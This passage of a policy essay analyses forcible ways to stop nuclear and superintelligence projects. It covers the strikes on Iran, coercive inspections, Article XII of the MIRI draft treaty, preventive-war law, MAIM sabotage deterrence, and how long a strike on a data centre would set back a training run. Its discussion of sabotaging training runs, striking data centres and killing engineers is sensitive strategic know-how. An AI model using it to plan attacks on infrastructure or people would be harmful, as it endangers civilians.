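Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later American bombers dropped fourteen bombs of over 13 tonnes each on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and missiles hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump declared the programme "obliterated". In July the Pentagon publicly estimated that the programme had been delayed by one to two years. Eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran a second time and again hit nuclear installations.

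Bombing can destroy centrifuges without destroying the uranium they have already enriched. Enriching Iran's 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade takes only about 1 per cent of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to that level. If a strike destroyed 99 per cent of the centrifuges but spared this stock, Iran could still produce its first bomb's worth of material roughly as quickly as it could have with every centrifuge intact and only natural uranium to feed them. The whole stock, about 440 kg, would fit in a few lorries.

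The IAEA knows how much highly enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025 but not where it is now. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November 2026 inspectors had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment. The agency has no access to the bombed sites, so it buys commercial satellite images. In February 2026 these showed "regular vehicular activity" at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its highly enriched uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell what it was for. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material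 from peaceful activity* reports, but he had no inspection to support this.

Before June 2025, inspectors had visited Iranian installations almost daily. The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but the attackers no longer know how much uranium it has. The timing made this worse, because the bombing began on 13 June 2025, the day inspectors were due at the new Isfahan enrichment plant, as Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*. Iran says that attacks have twice followed IAEA findings and that inspections give the attacks legal cover. The United States has since offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says this could tempt inspectors to spy.

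Air strikes did not settle the matter of Iran's enriched uranium. According to JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*, Trump was still insisting in June 2026 that Iran hand it over. Talks had meanwhile concentrated on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, whose closure Fuhrmann had listed years earlier among the likely harmful consequences of bombing Iran.

Destroying material from a distance takes very good information. In November 1943 Allied bombers set back a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research, but only by a few months. Saboteurs did more lasting damage in 1944, when they learned that the Germans were shipping the heavy water out by ferry and sank the ferry in a deep lake.

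Soldiers on the ground can secure nuclear material, but only if they make it a priority. When American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, the guards fled the Tuwaitha research centre, and looters emptied barrels of low-grade uranium so they could store water in the barrels. The IAEA later recovered nearly all of the uranium. Bomb-grade uranium would have been much more valuable to the looters and much easier to carry away.

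### Inspectors with an army behind them

In 2002 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, proposed "coercive inspections" of Iraq as a course between bombing and ordinary inspection. Its report, *Iraq: A New Approach*, edited by Jessica Mathews, called for the Security Council to create a powerful multinational force to take inspectors wherever they wanted to go in Iraq. The force would have aircraft and armoured units, and could stop movement by road and air around a site before the inspectors arrived. The United States would promise not to attack while the inspections were working, but if Iraq obstructed them, it would face an invasion to remove Saddam Hussein.

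Unlike bombers, troops who accompany inspectors can hold the building, open the containers and take the material away. This would suit a seizure better than it suited Iraq, because the force would know which site to go to rather than having to search a whole country.

But the host has to let the force in, and a government that has just expelled unarmed inspectors is very unlikely to admit armoured brigades. If the troops fight their way in, they are carrying out the invasion that the plan was meant to replace. Saddam Hussein also had reason to doubt the American promise, since overthrowing him had been official American policy since 1998. Soldiers who accompany inspectors learn the country's roads, defences and command posts, which makes the problem Coe and Vaynman describe much more severe. The Council would also have to agree on what counted as obstruction, and its decision would determine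 whether an invasion followed.

Events that winter tested part of the idea. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and Iraq readmitted inspectors after a four-year absence as American troops gathered in the Gulf. The inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections without a Carnegie force and found no active nuclear programme. In March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN teams, said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. The threat of force had got inspectors into the sites, but keeping an invasion army waiting was expensive, and American leaders did not believe the inspectors.

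### The MIRI draft's Protective Actions

Most arms-control treaties do not mention the use of force. Scher and colleagues devote an article of their agreement to it because they consider deterrence central and think it works better if everyone knows the terms. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence, or is about to start, may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware. The article applies equally to countries that have withdrawn or never joined.

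The draft requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, to come after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory, overthrow the government or take resources. Other members agree in advance not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate for it. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can respond to misuse with the same measures it uses against other violations.

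This review would be weakest in the most important cases, which are attacks by the United States or China. Because the Council works by consensus, either country could attack a data centre in the other, or in a third country, and then block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate would also be hard to keep, because a government that believes it has broken no rule, and whose largest data centre has been attacked, will decide for itself whether the action was measured.

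Governments have put a right of intervention into a treaty before. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of newly independent Cyprus, and each reserved the right to act alone if necessary, with the sole aim of restoring the constitutional order. Turkey invoked this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and Turkish troops still occupy the north. MIRI's draft bans annexation more explicitly, but only other governments could enforce the ban, and they might have to fight the intervener to do so.

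### The law on striking first

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence. Article 51, which Scher and colleagues invoke, preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a narrow right to forestall an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might produce a dangerous model in some months falls well short of that standard, and so does an enrichment plant that the host state seized within the past week.

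Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Few leaders condemned Israel's strike on Syria in 2007. Governments seem to judge such attacks largely by what they think of the target, so a host state has little idea where the legal line is.

Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before it was an imminent threat, when international law supports such attacks least. An open seizure makes an attack easier to justify politically, because the attacker can point to a breach that everyone has seen. But openness does not make the breach an armed attack, so the attacker would still need the Security Council's authority or the host's consent.

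A treaty could record each member's advance consent to the use of force on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether a government can make such consent irrevocable. Article 103 of the UN Charter also puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a country that never signed it, so the MIRI draft's claim to cover non-members depends entirely on its broad reading of self-defence.

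The laws of war also restrict what a state may attack. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations that could release radiation over civilians, though the United States and Israel have not ratified it. Data centres have no special protection, but they are civilian property unless they make an effective contribution to military action. If a data centre also hosts hospital records and payment systems, the attacker has to weigh the harm to patients and customers against the military gain.

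### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. It was published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state sees a rival pursuing decisive AI superiority, it will sabotage the rival's project. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists among the leading AI powers. The sabotage could start with spies or hackers covertly spoiling a training run, escalate to open cyberattacks on power stations and cooling systems, and end with missile strikes. To keep the stand-off stable, they suggest that states make these steps clear to each other and build large data centres away from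 cities.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. During the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before its rival succeeds, perhaps on weak evidence, and may have to act again a few months later. In 2025 three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison and warned that attacks on data centres could escalate. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued the same year that states could not see enough of each other's progress, that nobody had defined what would trigger an attack, and that sabotage might not stop a determined project.

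"AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option", a reply by Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja, argues that states can learn a great deal about AI companies through espionage and that deterrence has often worked without precise red lines. It proposes the point at which AI systems take over AI research as a line to watch. The reply is fairly convincing about red lines, since NATO never said exactly what would start a nuclear war, but it is weaker on whether sabotage works. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly wrote, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept expanding its program.

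Easy sabotage has another drawback, which follows from the simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's model. If a state can spoil a training run with little effort or risk, a slight suspicion is enough to justify it, and most of the projects hit will be harmless. A state that is repeatedly sabotaged despite obeying the rules loses much of its reason to obey them. An international regime would reduce the problem by giving saboteurs a clear violation to wait for, such as a host expelling inspectors from a monitored data centre, which other states could detect without spies.

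### What a strike on a data centre leaves behind

A large data centre is an easier target than Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, which is inside a mountain. It stands above ground, needs outdoor cooling equipment and depends on power lines. The Iranian drones that damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026 were far cheaper than what they hit. Destroying a data centre would release no radiation, so an attacker would have less to fear than if it destroyed a working reactor.

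The strike may still come too late, because developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model. Suppose a host is halfway through a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s when missiles destroy the site. It has a recent copy on disks elsewhere and 10,000 more H100s in other buildings. At 40 per cent utilisation, these would need almost five months to finish the run, and longer if the links between the buildings are slow. The attack would therefore delay the host by about four months. Without the copy, the host would have to start again and would need nine and a half months. If the model were already finished, the host could keep it on a disk, and the strike would destroy only the hardware for running it on a large scale and training its successor.

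The engineers would also survive if they were at home. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, and note a common belief that only a few hundred are critical. An attacker might consider killing them, as Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but scientists are generally civilians under the laws of war, and others have learned the same skills. Offering the engineers asylum, as the MIRI draft does for people who report violations, would remove some of them without killing anyone.

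The effect of a strike depends on the host. A small country that has seized its only large data centre, and can't buy more chips, might never recover from one successful strike. If the United States lost 100,000 H100s, it would lose less than a tenth of the capacity that Abecassis and colleagues counted in October 2025. Its enemies would have to strike dozens of sites, including some they had not found.

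### A host with nuclear weapons

Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes in countries that already had the bomb. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet leadership seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear plants in 1969, but neither government went ahead. Other countries have attacked nuclear-armed states. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. But Iraq was already under heavy bombing and Ukraine had been fighting an invasion for three years, so both had less to lose than a government at peace.

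The condition for preventive war explains most of this restraint. Suppose a government thinks a nuclear war would be fifty times as bad as living with the host's new AI system. Then a 2 per cent chance that a strike leads to nuclear war cancels the benefit of the strike, even if the strike is certain to work. The host can make that chance look higher than it is, for instance by announcing that it will treat an attack on its data centres like an attack on its missile bases. Covert sabotage is less risky than a missile strike but delays the host for less time.

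For anyone who believes, as Scher and colleagues do, that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a strike could be rational even at a very high risk of nuclear war, because the loss from doing nothing would be at least as great. Scher and colleagues expect world leaders to accept limited military action once they understand the danger. The threat of a strike deters only if the host's leaders are convinced that foreign governments believe in the danger firmly enough to risk their own cities. Host leaders who believed in it themselves would not want to train the model, so the threat is aimed at leaders who think the danger is exaggerated. They are likely to suspect that other governments privately think so too.
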